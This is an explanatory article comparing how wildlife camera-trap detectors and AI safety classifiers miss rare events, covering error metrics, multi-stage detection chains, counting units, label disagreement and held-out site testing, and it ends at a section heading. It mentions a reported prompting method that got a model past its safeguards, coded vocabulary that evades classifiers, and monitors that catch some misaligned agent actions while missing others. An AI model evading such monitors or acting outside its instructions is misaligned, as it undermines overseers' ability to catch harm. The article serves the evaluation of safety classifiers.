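# Measuring how often safety classifiers miss rare harms: lessons from wildlife camera traps

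## Camera traps, safety classifiers and how misses are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores the inputs, outputs or activity of an AI system for a defined harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can raise an alarm over something harmless, which is a false alarm, or fail to raise one over something harmful, which is a miss. Developers learn of false alarms fairly quickly, because a blocked user complains or a reviewer opens the file and finds nothing wrong. A miss leaves no alarm to investigate, so nobody knows how many there are until someone measures them.

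Wildlife biologists have a similar problem with the machine-learning models that sort images from camera traps, which are unattended cameras. These models miss animals more often at new sites, at night, and when the animals are juveniles or belong to rare species. Biologists have spent years working out how much more often.

Detecting animals in camera-trap images and detecting harms with safety classifiers are alike in ways that matter for testing: the target is often rare, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, and the model runs in places unlike the ones that supplied its training data. But some people deliberately try to evade safety classifiers, whereas foxes don't try to evade detectors. What counts as a harm also depends on a company's written policy, while the definition of a fox is fairly well settled in biology. Few published sources draw this comparison, and testers have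 to check that it holds at each step before relying on it.

### The two-stage camera-trap pipeline

A camera trap takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it. Biologists use the pictures to locate threatened species, identify important habitats and study when animals are active. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that about 70% of the pictures are empty, meaning they show no animal, and attributes this to a high rate of false triggers. Burst mode, in which one trigger produces a rapid series of frames, adds more empty pictures because the animal may appear in only one or two frames. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) gives burst mode as the main reason an animal detector filtered out as empty many images that had a species label in a public collection.

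To cope with the volume, Beery and colleagues split the work into two stages. A detector first draws a box around each animal in the image, of any species. A classifier then identifies the species from the cropped box alone. Cropping removes most of the background, which changes from site to site, so the classifier has less to learn. The split also lets many projects share one detector while each trains a classifier for its local fauna.

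The detector in most of these pipelines is MegaDetector, whose only labels are animal, person and vehicle. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for the detection step and says it carries over well to new regions because its label list is short. Morris, one of its developers, notes that people mainly use it to remove blank images. The British wildlife system in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) still follows this design, running MegaDetector v6 exactly as released and passing only the animal boxes to its own species classifier. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) uses the same two stages for real-time alerts, and keeps the detector's label on person and vehicle boxes so that they can also trigger alerts.

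In a trial in Idaho, Beery and colleagues ran their detector over 4.8 million images from six regions of the state in under three days, using 16 machines with one graphics processor each. They then dropped every image without a confident detection. The project's owner at the state's wildlife agency estimated that this spared staff from reviewing about 80% of the images. Staff would therefore not see any animals the detector missed in those images. The team checked the detector against species labels, which existed for 0.76 million of the images, and reported an average precision between 0.885 and 0.988 depending on the region. Average precision summarises performance over all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score, so it does not give the number of animals missed at the threshold the project used.

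Losses also compound from one stage to the next. If the detector finds 95% of the foxes and the species classifier correctly names 90% of the foxes that reach it, the pipeline finds 85.5%. A team that tests only the second stage can easily overlook this. The builders of the British system cut their training crops from boxes that MegaDetector had scored at 0.25 or higher, and *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which covers African tropical forests, used a threshold of 0.5. An animal that scored below the threshold never became a crop, so a test that used only these crops would leave out all of the detector's misses.

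### Safety classifiers in current use

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a restricted biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. After an alarm, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. An August 2026 update cut re-routed requests by about 85%.

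OpenAI uses two tiers of classifiers, arranged much like the camera-trap pipeline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast topical classifiers first pick out messages related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. A slower model, the safety reasoner, then decides which listed category of threat, if any, the response falls under, and blocks high-risk responses. An account that is flagged enough times may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI bans it in serious cases. A separate monitor checks whether the AI agent itself acts outside its instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. Because that monitor runs alongside the agent's work, harm can occur before it intervenes, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss some misaligned behaviour.

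*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that informed the misuse detectors now running in the public versions of Gemini. These detectors are activation probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal numerical states as input. Probes take very little compute, so they suit a first pass over all traffic. Anthropic uses one this way, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because a flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused immediately. The camera-trap detector can also tolerate more false positives when a second stage checks what it flags. In both systems, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second.

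### Counting the errors

Suppose a safety classifier screens 1,000,000 records, each one exchange between a user and a model, and 100 of the records are harmful. Those 100 are the positives, and their share of all records, 0.01%, is the prevalence. The classifier flags 90 of the positives and 0.5% of the harmless records.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
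| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of positives that raise an alarm, here 90%. The other ten positives are misses, or false negatives. The false-negative rate is the share of positives that are missed, here 10%, and it always equals one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that raise an alarm, here 0.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 90 out of 5,090, or about 1.8%. A reviewer would have to open about 57 records to find each real harm.

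Accuracy, the share of all records that the classifier gets right, is 99.5% here. A system that never raises an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be right about all 999,900 harmless records and wrong only about the 100 harmful ones. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, recommend that ecologists report measures such as precision and recall for this kind of work, because accuracy hides the trade-off between the two types of error.

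Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 70% of camera-trap images are empty, the prevalence of animals is 30%. An animal detector with the same recall and false-positive rate as the safety classifier above would have a precision of almost 99%. Finding one scarce species among millions of images is a rare-event problem, unlike finding any animal at all, so it is the part of wildlife work that most resembles the search for rare harms.

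Published figures for AI systems usually fill in only part of the table. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, which gives a false-negative rate of 17.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 33.8% and 1%, so the newer system missed about half as often but refused more harmless requests. These rates count both the main model's own refusals and outright blocks, so they describe the whole system, not the classifier alone. Calculating precision in live use would also require knowing how common harmful requests are there.

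Anthropic's figure, from the other row of the table, is a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, measured over one month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the million-record example, that rate would reduce false alarms from 5,000 to 500 and raise precision to about 15%. There would still be ten misses, because a false-positive rate does not measure recall.

All of these rates are measured at one particular threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms with Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but that the cybersecurity classifiers block anyway, in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

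### Three kinds of deployment shift

A false-negative rate from a test applies only to data like the test data. Deployment shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. There are several kinds of shift, and they do not all affect the same metrics.

Sometimes the inputs look different from those a classifier was trained and tested on. A species classifier trained on images from one region may do badly in another, where the backgrounds differ, and Beery and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as catastrophic in some cases. A change that looks drastic to a person can also be harmless. The version of their detector used in Idaho had seen no camera-trap images with snow in training, but it performed very well on snowy ones. For safety classifiers, one such change is the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues found that existing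 probes generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New probe designs dealt with the length problem, but broad generalisation also required training on more varied data. Shifts of this kind can lower recall directly, and the drop can't be detected from the old test results.

In other cases the inputs look the same but the prevalence changes. A biologist who switches a camera to burst mode may get many more empty frames from the same animals at the same spot. For safety classifiers, prevalence often changes most between the test and the launch. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. Harm is presumably far more common in this mixture than in ordinary use, where serious cases seem to be rare. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company, 42 (0.083%) drew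 a flag for misaligned behaviour at the higher severity levels. That count leaves out any cases the labelling missed. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety in external use, where the data differ.

In the million-record example, if only 10 records are harmful instead of 100 and both error rates hold, the classifier catches 9, misses 1 and still raises about 5,000 false alarms. Precision drops from 1.8% to 0.18%, so a team that watched only precision would conclude that the classifier had got worse. If 1,000 records are harmful, precision rises to about 15% and the team would think the classifier had improved, although misses rise from 10 to 100.

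New classes can also appear, and a species classifier cannot recognise an animal that is not on its fixed list. *DeepForestVisionV2* extended the 35 classes of its predecessor so that biologists could tell apart more of the tree-dwelling primates, birds, waterside animals and domestic species. A test set from before such a change contains no labelled positives of the new class, so the false-negative rate measured on it excludes misses of that class.

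Something similar happened to Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have withheld. Anthropic judged the behaviour low-risk but trained a new classifier to target it. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that, for some changes of this sort, staff can update the policies the company's safety reasoner uses faster than they could retrain a classifier. Camera-trap projects have no such shortcut for adding a species to an existing model. Beery and colleagues found that the retraining takes as much machine-learning expertise as building a model from scratch.

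## Deciding what counts as a miss

A false-negative rate covers only the cases that a classifier processed. If an animal walks past a camera trap without setting it off, there is no image for the detector to miss. Similarly, a harmful conversation can take place in a product that has no classifier. A reviewer can also wrongly dismiss a harmful conversation that the classifier flagged. A tester who reports a miss rate has to state which of these failures it includes.

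### Where camera traps lose animals

Researchers normally can't count the animals a camera trap misses, because the trap's own pictures are their only record. Findlay, Briers and White (2020), in *Component processes of detection probability in camera-trap studies*, got round this by also filming the same ground continuously with closed-circuit television. They set up camera traps beside a woodland path in Scotland used by foxes and badgers, and in an enclosure in England with two captive otters. By matching time stamps, they could tell for each passing animal whether the camera trap had triggered and whether the animal appeared in the trap's footage.

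They treat detection as four stages. The animal has to pass the camera, its body heat has to trigger the sensor, the camera has to start recording in time to register the animal, and the picture has to be good enough for the purpose of the study. The probability of detecting an animal that is present in the area is the product of the four:

P(detection) = P(pass | presence) × P(trigger | pass) × P(registration | trigger) × P(quality | registration)

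The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to the animals that got through the stage before it. Findlay and colleagues used the television footage to measure the last three probabilities.

In every combination of species and camera, the sensor failed to trigger on at least 20% of passes. It missed animals even at close range. At a distance of one metre, the models of Findlay and colleagues predicted a trigger for 69% of passes by foxes, 58% by trotting or running badgers and 74% by trotting or running dry otters. They summarise the loss on close passes as over 20% for all three species, but the predicted trigger rates were higher for walking animals, at 88% for badgers and 93% for otters.

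Losses at the registration stage depended mostly on the camera's settings. When the main camera model took still images, it started about half a second after the trigger, and 96–98% of triggers registered the otter. In video mode it took 2.4 seconds to start, and only 65–79% of triggers registered the otter. The researchers passed a video at the quality stage only if the animal's head was visible in the first frame. About 68% of the badger videos and 64% of the fox videos passed, but only 38% of the videos of dry otters did.

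The worst results came from otters walking straight out of the water towards a camera, since wet fur hides body heat. Out of 28 such passes, the main camera in video mode triggered on 11 and registered 7, so it lost three-quarters of them. In still mode it triggered on 12 and registered all 12. Switching to still images stopped the registration failures but made almost no difference to how often the sensor triggered.

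Faster movement made both triggering and registration less likely. Greater distance made triggering less likely, because less heat reaches the sensor and more vegetation blocks it, but it made registration on the main camera's videos more likely. Findlay and colleagues suggest that a distant animal takes longer to cross the camera's field of view, so it is more often still there when recording starts. Someone who measured only whether the camera produced a usable picture would see these two opposite effects of distance combined and might not find the cause of either.

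A second study, *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process* (Kays, Hody and colleagues, 2021), covers the stage before the trigger. The researchers placed 56 cameras ten metres apart in a small plot of North Carolina forest and reconstructed each animal's path from the pictures. Deer triggered 91% of the cameras they passed, and 95% of those triggers produced an identifiable picture, so the cameras recorded about 86% of passes. For gray foxes the figures were 42% and 70%, so the cameras recorded about 29% of passes. These estimates are less direct than the television footage because the researchers had to infer some of the passes. The fox estimate also comes from only four paths.

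Kays and colleagues also found that an animal crossing the plot had only a 6–11% chance of passing any given camera. They calculated that perfect sensors and shutters would raise the daily chance of detecting a gray fox at one camera from 0.5% to 1.6%. Most of the missed animals never walked in front of the camera.

### The same chain for a safety classifier

A harm that a classifier is supposed to help stop also has to get through several stages. The traffic has to reach the classifier, the score has to pass the threshold, a reviewer has to agree with the alarm, and someone has to act on it:

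P(stopped) = P(reached | harm) × P(alarm | reached) × P(reviewer agrees | alarm) × P(action | reviewer agrees)

This adapts the camera-trap formula and is not a published result. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful cases and the stages have the following success rates, invented for illustration.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harms lost | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic reaches the classifier | 95% | 50 | 950 |
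| Score passes the threshold | 90% | 95 | 855 |
| Reviewer agrees | 80% | 171 | 684 |
| Someone acts | 100% | 0 | 684 |

Since 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, about 32% of harms go unstopped even though someone acts on every case the reviewers confirm. The classifier's false-negative rate is 10%, which accounts for 95 of the 316 unstopped harms per 1,000. Raising its recall from 90% to 99% would still leave 25% of harms unstopped, while raising the reviewers' rate from 80% to 95% would leave 19%.

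Multiplying the rates is valid only if each is measured on the cases that reach its stage. A team might test its reviewers on blatant examples and find that they confirm 95%. If many real alarms are borderline cases that score just above the threshold, the reviewers will probably confirm fewer, and the product will be too high. Systems that block automatically have fewer stages. For example, when Anthropic's biology classifiers re-route a request to a weaker model, nobody has to review the alarm first.

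In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. The detection worked, and the dispute is about what happened afterwards. People reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it for violating its usage policy but did not tell the police. OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) that it had considered a referral to the police but had found no credible or imminent planning. Its threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

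People who were at the school allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI disputes this account of its decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

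If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers agreed with the classifier's flag, and the failure was that OpenAI didn't act on it. OpenAI says the review concluded that the case fell below the threshold for referral. Either way, a test of the classifier alone would count this case as a success, because the classifier flagged the account. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but a tester can measure how often flagged cases of this kind are referred.

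### Images and events, messages and users

The shooter had a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company has a system for finding banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. A tester who counts accounts would record one catch and one miss, while a tester who counts users would have to decide whether catching someone once is enough.

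Camera-trap projects face a similar choice between images and events, where an event is a series of images of the same animal or group. Martin and DeWitt (2025), in *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©*, tested both on 193,226 images from ten cameras in Ontario's forests. They wanted to remove as many empty images as possible before staff reviewed the rest. People had found target animals or humans in 12,530 of the images.

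Martin and DeWitt first judged each image separately at a threshold of 0.005, the lowest confidence score that MegaDetector gave to any detection. This removed 38% of the images and missed 179 of the occupied ones, or 1.4%. They then raised the threshold to 0.67 but kept every image taken within 15 minutes of one that passed it. This removed 83% of the images and missed 104 of the occupied ones, or 0.8%. They estimated that the second method would have cut the staff's work on these images from 80 hours to 14.

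The second method changed both the threshold and the grouping, but Martin and DeWitt's figures let us separate their effects. At a threshold of 0.67 without grouping, MegaDetector missed 1,742 occupied images, about 14%. Keeping the neighbouring images recovered 94% of those, because MegaDetector often missed an animal in one frame but found it with high confidence in another, and one such detection was enough to keep the rest of the group.

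Grouping images into events can't help when the detector misses an animal in every frame. The 104 missed images came from 23 events, an average of about 4.5 each. The cameras took five images per trigger, which suggests MegaDetector often missed whole bursts, perhaps because a branch hid the animal throughout.

The same thing can happen with messages. Suppose a harmful conversation contains five harmful messages, the classifier catches each one half of the time, and a single alarm is enough to catch the conversation. If the misses are independent, the recall for conversations is

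1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, or about 97%.

If the classifier always catches either all five messages or none, the recall is 50%. Both classifiers have the same recall for single messages, so testing on single messages won't show the difference between them.

Most real classifiers probably fall in between. Suppose a fifth of harmful conversations use a coded vocabulary that the classifier never recognises, and it catches 62.5% of the messages in the others. Its recall for single messages is still 50%. Even if misses in the other conversations are independent, its recall for conversations is about 79%, and longer conversations cannot raise it above 80%. The only safe way to measure recall for conversations is to run whole conversations through the system.

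False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a classifier has a 0.5% chance of flagging each harmless message, independently of the others, it will flag about 2.5% of harmless conversations with five messages and 22% of those with fifty. Reporting recall by conversation but false alarms by message therefore makes the system look better than using the same unit for both.

Prolific users can distort a count of messages. If a classifier catches all 900 harmful messages from one user but misses the single harmful message sent by each of 100 others, its recall is 90% for messages and about 1% for users. Messages from one user also carry less statistical information than the same number from different users, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

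The best unit for counting misses is usually the one that the response acts on. A block stops a message, so messages are the natural unit for testing it, while a ban applies to an account and a police referral to a person. When the unit is a conversation, timing also matters. If the AI model gives dangerous instructions in its second reply and the classifier raises the alarm at the fifth, the classifier has identified the conversation but has not prevented the harm. A tester should count that as a miss if the system is meant to prevent harm, but can count it as a catch if the system looks for accounts to ban.

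### Who decides the truth

All of these rates compare the classifier's output with a label that somebody supplied. Martin and DeWitt assumed that their staff's labels were correct, and before the test they dropped 124 images because fog, blur or poor focus made it impossible to tell whether they showed an animal. These were a tiny share of 193,226 images, but if all 124 contained animals and MegaDetector missed every one, the share of occupied images missed would rise from 0.8% to 1.8%. How a tester handles unclear cases can therefore affect the measured miss rate more than the choice between two good detectors.

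Experts can also disagree about clear pictures. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, asked 27 wildlife biologists to label photographs as bobcat, Canada lynx or unknown. The two cats look alike, but all the photographs were in focus and none showed a distant animal. The experts all agreed on only 24% of the 259 photographs presented without a location. On 39%, at least one expert chose bobcat and another chose lynx.

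Gooliaff and Hodges measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of experts agreed about a photograph 79% of the time on average. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.64. When the experts unknowingly relabelled 40 of the photographs ten weeks later, they changed seven of their own answers on average.

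The photographs came from the public and nobody could confirm the species independently, so the experts' disagreement does not show how often they were wrong. A partial check was possible for 102 photographs from places where only one of the two cats is known to live. About 4% of the experts' species labels for these photographs were wrong, but the majority was right for all except three, which most experts labelled unknown. Relying on a single expert is therefore riskier than relying on a panel. Gooliaff and Hodges recommend at least five experts for species that look alike, because a majority of five had a better than 90% chance of matching the majority of all 27. They also warn that even a majority can be wrong.

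Other biologists thought this too pessimistic. In *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, Thornton, King and colleagues (2019) gave 56 trained undergraduates a visual guide and 40 sets of photographs of the same two species, with three to five photographs of each animal. The students' kappa was 0.87, much higher than the experts'. In their reply, *Error rates in wildlife image classification*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2019) accepted that training and extra photographs help, but pointed out that the students still got 3.4% of their answers wrong and that many camera-trap detections consist of a single image. Reviewers who label harms should probably also be trained and shown the whole conversation. Some cases will remain uncertain even then, so reviewers need a way to mark them as uncertain.

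Small labelling errors can greatly distort measured recall when harms are rare. In the million-record example, suppose the test set's reviewers recognise all 100 real harms but also mark 0.1% of the harmless records, about 1,000, as harmful. The classifier correctly ignores almost all of these mislabelled records, but the test counts each one it ignores as a miss. Measured recall falls to about 9%, although the true figure is 90%. The remedy is to have several people check every apparent miss, along with a sample of the apparent catches to avoid favouring the classifier.

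Reviewers' errors can also make a classifier look better. If they overlook five of the ten harms that the classifier missed, the test contains 95 known harms, including five misses, and the false-negative rate appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. The Ontario results suggest that the same cases are difficult for both people and models. With grouping, MegaDetector missed 0.4% of the images of snowshoe hares but 32% of those that staff had labelled "unknown mammal species", often because the animal was small or hard to see.

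One response is to report results separately for easy and disputed cases. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, did this with images from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label African wildlife. They measured disagreement among the volunteers by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of volunteers who chose species i. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out. Hockerts and colleagues grouped test images into three bands by entropy, with 2,635 images in the band with the least disagreement, 298 in the middle band and 49 in the band with the most. An overall accuracy figure would therefore mostly describe images that people found easy. They also compared models trained only on unanimous labels with models trained on labels that at least 66% of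 volunteers supported. A safety team could break down its false-negative rate by reviewer agreement, though 49 cases would give only a rough estimate for the hardest group.

Adding more experts can't settle every dispute about harm, because harm labels depend on a written policy. Wildlife projects also make some policy choices. Martin and DeWitt counted 2,120 images of squirrels, songbirds and other animals outside their target list as empty, so correctly detecting a squirrel counted as a false alarm. But that choice only determined which species the project wanted to find. It didn't affect whether an animal was a lynx or a bobcat, which Gooliaff and Hodges say physical or genetic evidence can settle.

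No test can settle whether a conversation meets a company's criteria for a police referral the way a DNA test can identify an animal. OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The correct label for the same conversations has therefore changed from "do not refer" to "refer".

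A policy change can alter the false-negative rate of a classifier that has not changed. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 harms under the old policy, and a broader policy adds 50 cases of which the classifier catches 20, its false-negative rate rises from 10% to 27%. To compare the two periods, a tester has to keep the original conversations and relabel them all under one version of the policy.

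## Testing at sites the model has never seen

A false-negative rate also depends on where the test cases came from. Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling all the labelled data, training on most of it and testing on the rest. The same sites then appear in both parts, so the test measures how well the classifier works at sites it was trained on. A biologist setting up a new camera, or a company selling its AI model to a new customer, needs to know how well the classifier works elsewhere. A held-out site test measures this by using only data from sites that were not used for training or tuning.

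### The Caltech experiment

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran an early controlled test of how well a model recognizes animals at sites it has never seen. They picked 20 camera locations at random from a larger collection in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images in 15 animal classes, plus empty images. All the cameras were in one region, so a new site had a different background but mostly the same animals.

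The researchers used nine of the sites only for testing and a tenth site to decide when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife to the comparison. The training set had 13,553 images, and the test sets had 15,827 from the training sites and 23,275 from new ones.

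The table gives the share of animal images, or of bursts in the last row, that the species classifier got wrong.

| What the classifier received | Error at known sites | Error at new sites | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% | 115% |
| Crops around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 140% |
| Crops, with a burst counted as correct if any frame was | 5.5% | 12.1% | 118% |

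If the classifier labels a bobcat as a domestic cat, that is one error in this table, and it is a miss for anyone looking for bobcats. Cropping more than halved the errors at both kinds of site, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at sites the model had seen. The last row is a best case, because only someone who already knows the answer can pick the frame that the classifier labeled correctly. When Beery and colleagues used the classifier's most confident frame instead, the error rate rose from 7.1% to 15.8%.

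The change of site reduced accuracy less when the models only had to find animals, not name them. The detectors' mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box well enough, fell from about 77% at familiar sites to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each burst, it was about 85% at both. Even so, reaching 95% recall meant accepting a precision of 1%, or 99 wrong detections for each correct one. A project that needed to find 95% of animals could not have used these detectors, despite their good average scores.

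The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably did not cause the gap in accuracy between known and new sites. Adding more images from the same training sites did not close the gap. Training on a quarter, half and all of the images from each site gave accuracies at new sites of 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Adding training sites beyond the second made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. They also estimated that it would take 10,000 training images of a species to reach the error rate at new sites that 500 gave at known sites. The lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely, so the factor of 20 is rough.

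Another possibility is that the nine new sites were harder. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested nine models on crops from the Caltech images after training them only on other data. Every Caltech site was new to these models, yet all nine did worse on the images from the 2018 study's new sites. CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, got 39.1% right at the sites that had been "known" in 2018 and 34.7% at the "new" ones. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from the pictures. It is hard to say how much, because a difference between two such low accuracies can't simply be subtracted from the 2018 figures.

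### Why a familiar background helps

A camera trap stays in one place, so thousands of its images show the same trees and rocks. Each Caltech site also had its own mix of species. If most of the animals at one site are raccoons, a model can often get the right answer by recognising the background. This leads to errors at a new site, where the background is unfamiliar or resembles a place with different animals. Cropping the images around the animal makes the model rely less on the background, but some of it remains, and the lighting and camera angle still differ between sites.

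Shuffling images one by one adds a second problem. The images in a burst are only about a second apart and can be almost identical. Suppose 80% of the images go into training at random and a test image comes from a burst of five. The chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998, or 99.8%.

The test then partly measures memorization of training pictures. By alternating days, the Caltech researchers kept almost all such pairs from being split between training and test, so their error rates at known sites are probably higher than a shuffled test would have given.

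### Tests with more cameras

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, found a similar drop in accuracy using 47,279 images from 36 places in Canada. Their best model identified 95.6% of images correctly at known sites and 68.7% at new ones. An earlier study by other researchers had found a smaller drop, which Schneider and colleagues attributed to its millions of training images and its use of only one new site. They recommend rotating which sites are held out so that the test covers many of them.

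*WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmarks for deployment shift, includes a much larger test. For its wildlife benchmark, iWildCam, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. They trained on 243 cameras, tuned on 32 others and tested on another 48. They also tested on new days at the training cameras, and kept all the images from a burst in the same part of the data.

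Their main measure was macro F1. For each species, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the per-species F1 scores, so a species with ten images counts as much as one with thousands. It fell from 47.0 at known cameras to 31.0 at new ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, because it depends mostly on common species and on empty images, which made up about a third of the data.

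The choice of held-out cameras also mattered. The model's accuracy was higher at the 48 test cameras than at the 32 tuning cameras (71.6% against 62.7%), but its macro F1 was lower (31.0 against 37.4). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in which species were present and how many images were empty. A tester with only one group of cameras could have reached a different conclusion about how well the model handles new sites, depending on which group it was.

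Three training methods meant to improve performance in unfamiliar settings helped little or made it worse. The best raised macro F1 at the test cameras from 31.0 to 32.8. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance, so these results don't establish how often a new setting lowers performance in general. They also found real shifts that barely lowered it.

The researchers propose testing two models on the same images to separate the effect of unfamiliar sites from that of hard ones. One model trains only on other sites, while the other also trains on some images from the test sites. Because the test images are the same, their difficulty can't explain a difference in scores. They did not run this comparison for iWildCam because they expected the known and new cameras to be about equally hard, given how many were assigned at random. That assumption is less safe for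 the Caltech study, which compared ten sites with nine.

Cropping helped much more in one tropical forest than it had in the Caltech study. In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022) tested models across forest with different levels of disturbance. At new cameras in forest with a level of disturbance included in training, the mean F1 was 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 1. At levels not included in training, it was 0.27, rising to 0.41 when the training images covered several other levels. With cropped images, it reached 0.73 at these unfamiliar levels, close to the overall score of 0.77 for crops. But Norman and colleagues point out that cropping loses the animals the detector misses.

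### Camera-trap models in 2026

Newer models are first trained on huge general collections of images, and they do very well at some new sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that covers more than 800,000 species, at 546 cameras. The model had the list of species at each camera but no training images from there. Accuracy, averaged over species and time periods, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These figures cover only animals that a detector found with confidence above 0.8.

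The researchers then followed each camera over time, updating the model with all the labelled images up to that point and testing it on the next period, usually a month. At 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of accuracies, the simplest update lowered average accuracy from 75.8%, the figure without any update, to 53.2%. A more careful update, which changed fewer of the model's parameters and corrected for rare species, reached 82.2%. The same method reached 90.4% when it could also train on images from the later periods. New images from a known site can therefore differ from the training images as the seasons and animals change, and retraining on old images does not guarantee better results on new ones.

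Jeon and colleagues also asked whether the model's confidence could predict its accuracy at a new camera. Average confidence rose with accuracy, but only moderately, and many cameras did not fit the pattern. A team therefore can't estimate accuracy at a new site from confidence scores alone and has to label some of the images from there.

Moving a model to another continent is harder still. In tests by Santamaria and colleagues, a version of CLIP adapted to African images identified 84.8% of them correctly, but only 16.2% of images from the Caltech study's new sites. The accuracy of their model, *WildIng*, which adds text descriptions of each animal, fell from 90.7% to 40.0%. The two collections also have different species, so these drops reflect the change in species as well as location.

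The same researchers also trained seven models on the original Caltech training sites, and all seven still did worse at new sites than at known ones, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The best, WildCLIP, had error rates of 8.3% at known sites and 15.5% at new ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% for cropped images in 2018. The comparison is rough because the test images were not exactly the same, but most of the progress appears to have been at new sites.

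The accuracy of field tools is similarly uneven. *DeepForestVisionV2* was 86% accurate on a validation set from cameras that were not used in training. When the full pipeline was run on new videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda, accuracy was 89% in the forest interior, 72% on riverbanks and 86% at the park's edge. Macro F1 on riverbanks was only 0.59, compared with 0.82 in validation. Its developers warn that validation scores overstate performance in the field. The Ugandan videos do not test the model in a new region either, because the project that recorded them also supplied 165,942 videos for training and validation.

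In an earlier comparison in the same park, the first DeepForestVision outperformed SpeciesNet, a general species classifier, by 37.7% in accuracy. SpeciesNet processes only photographs, so the researchers had to adapt it to video. The result is a reason to test a general model locally before using it, but weak evidence of how well SpeciesNet classifies photographs elsewhere.

### Safety classifiers on prompts from new sources

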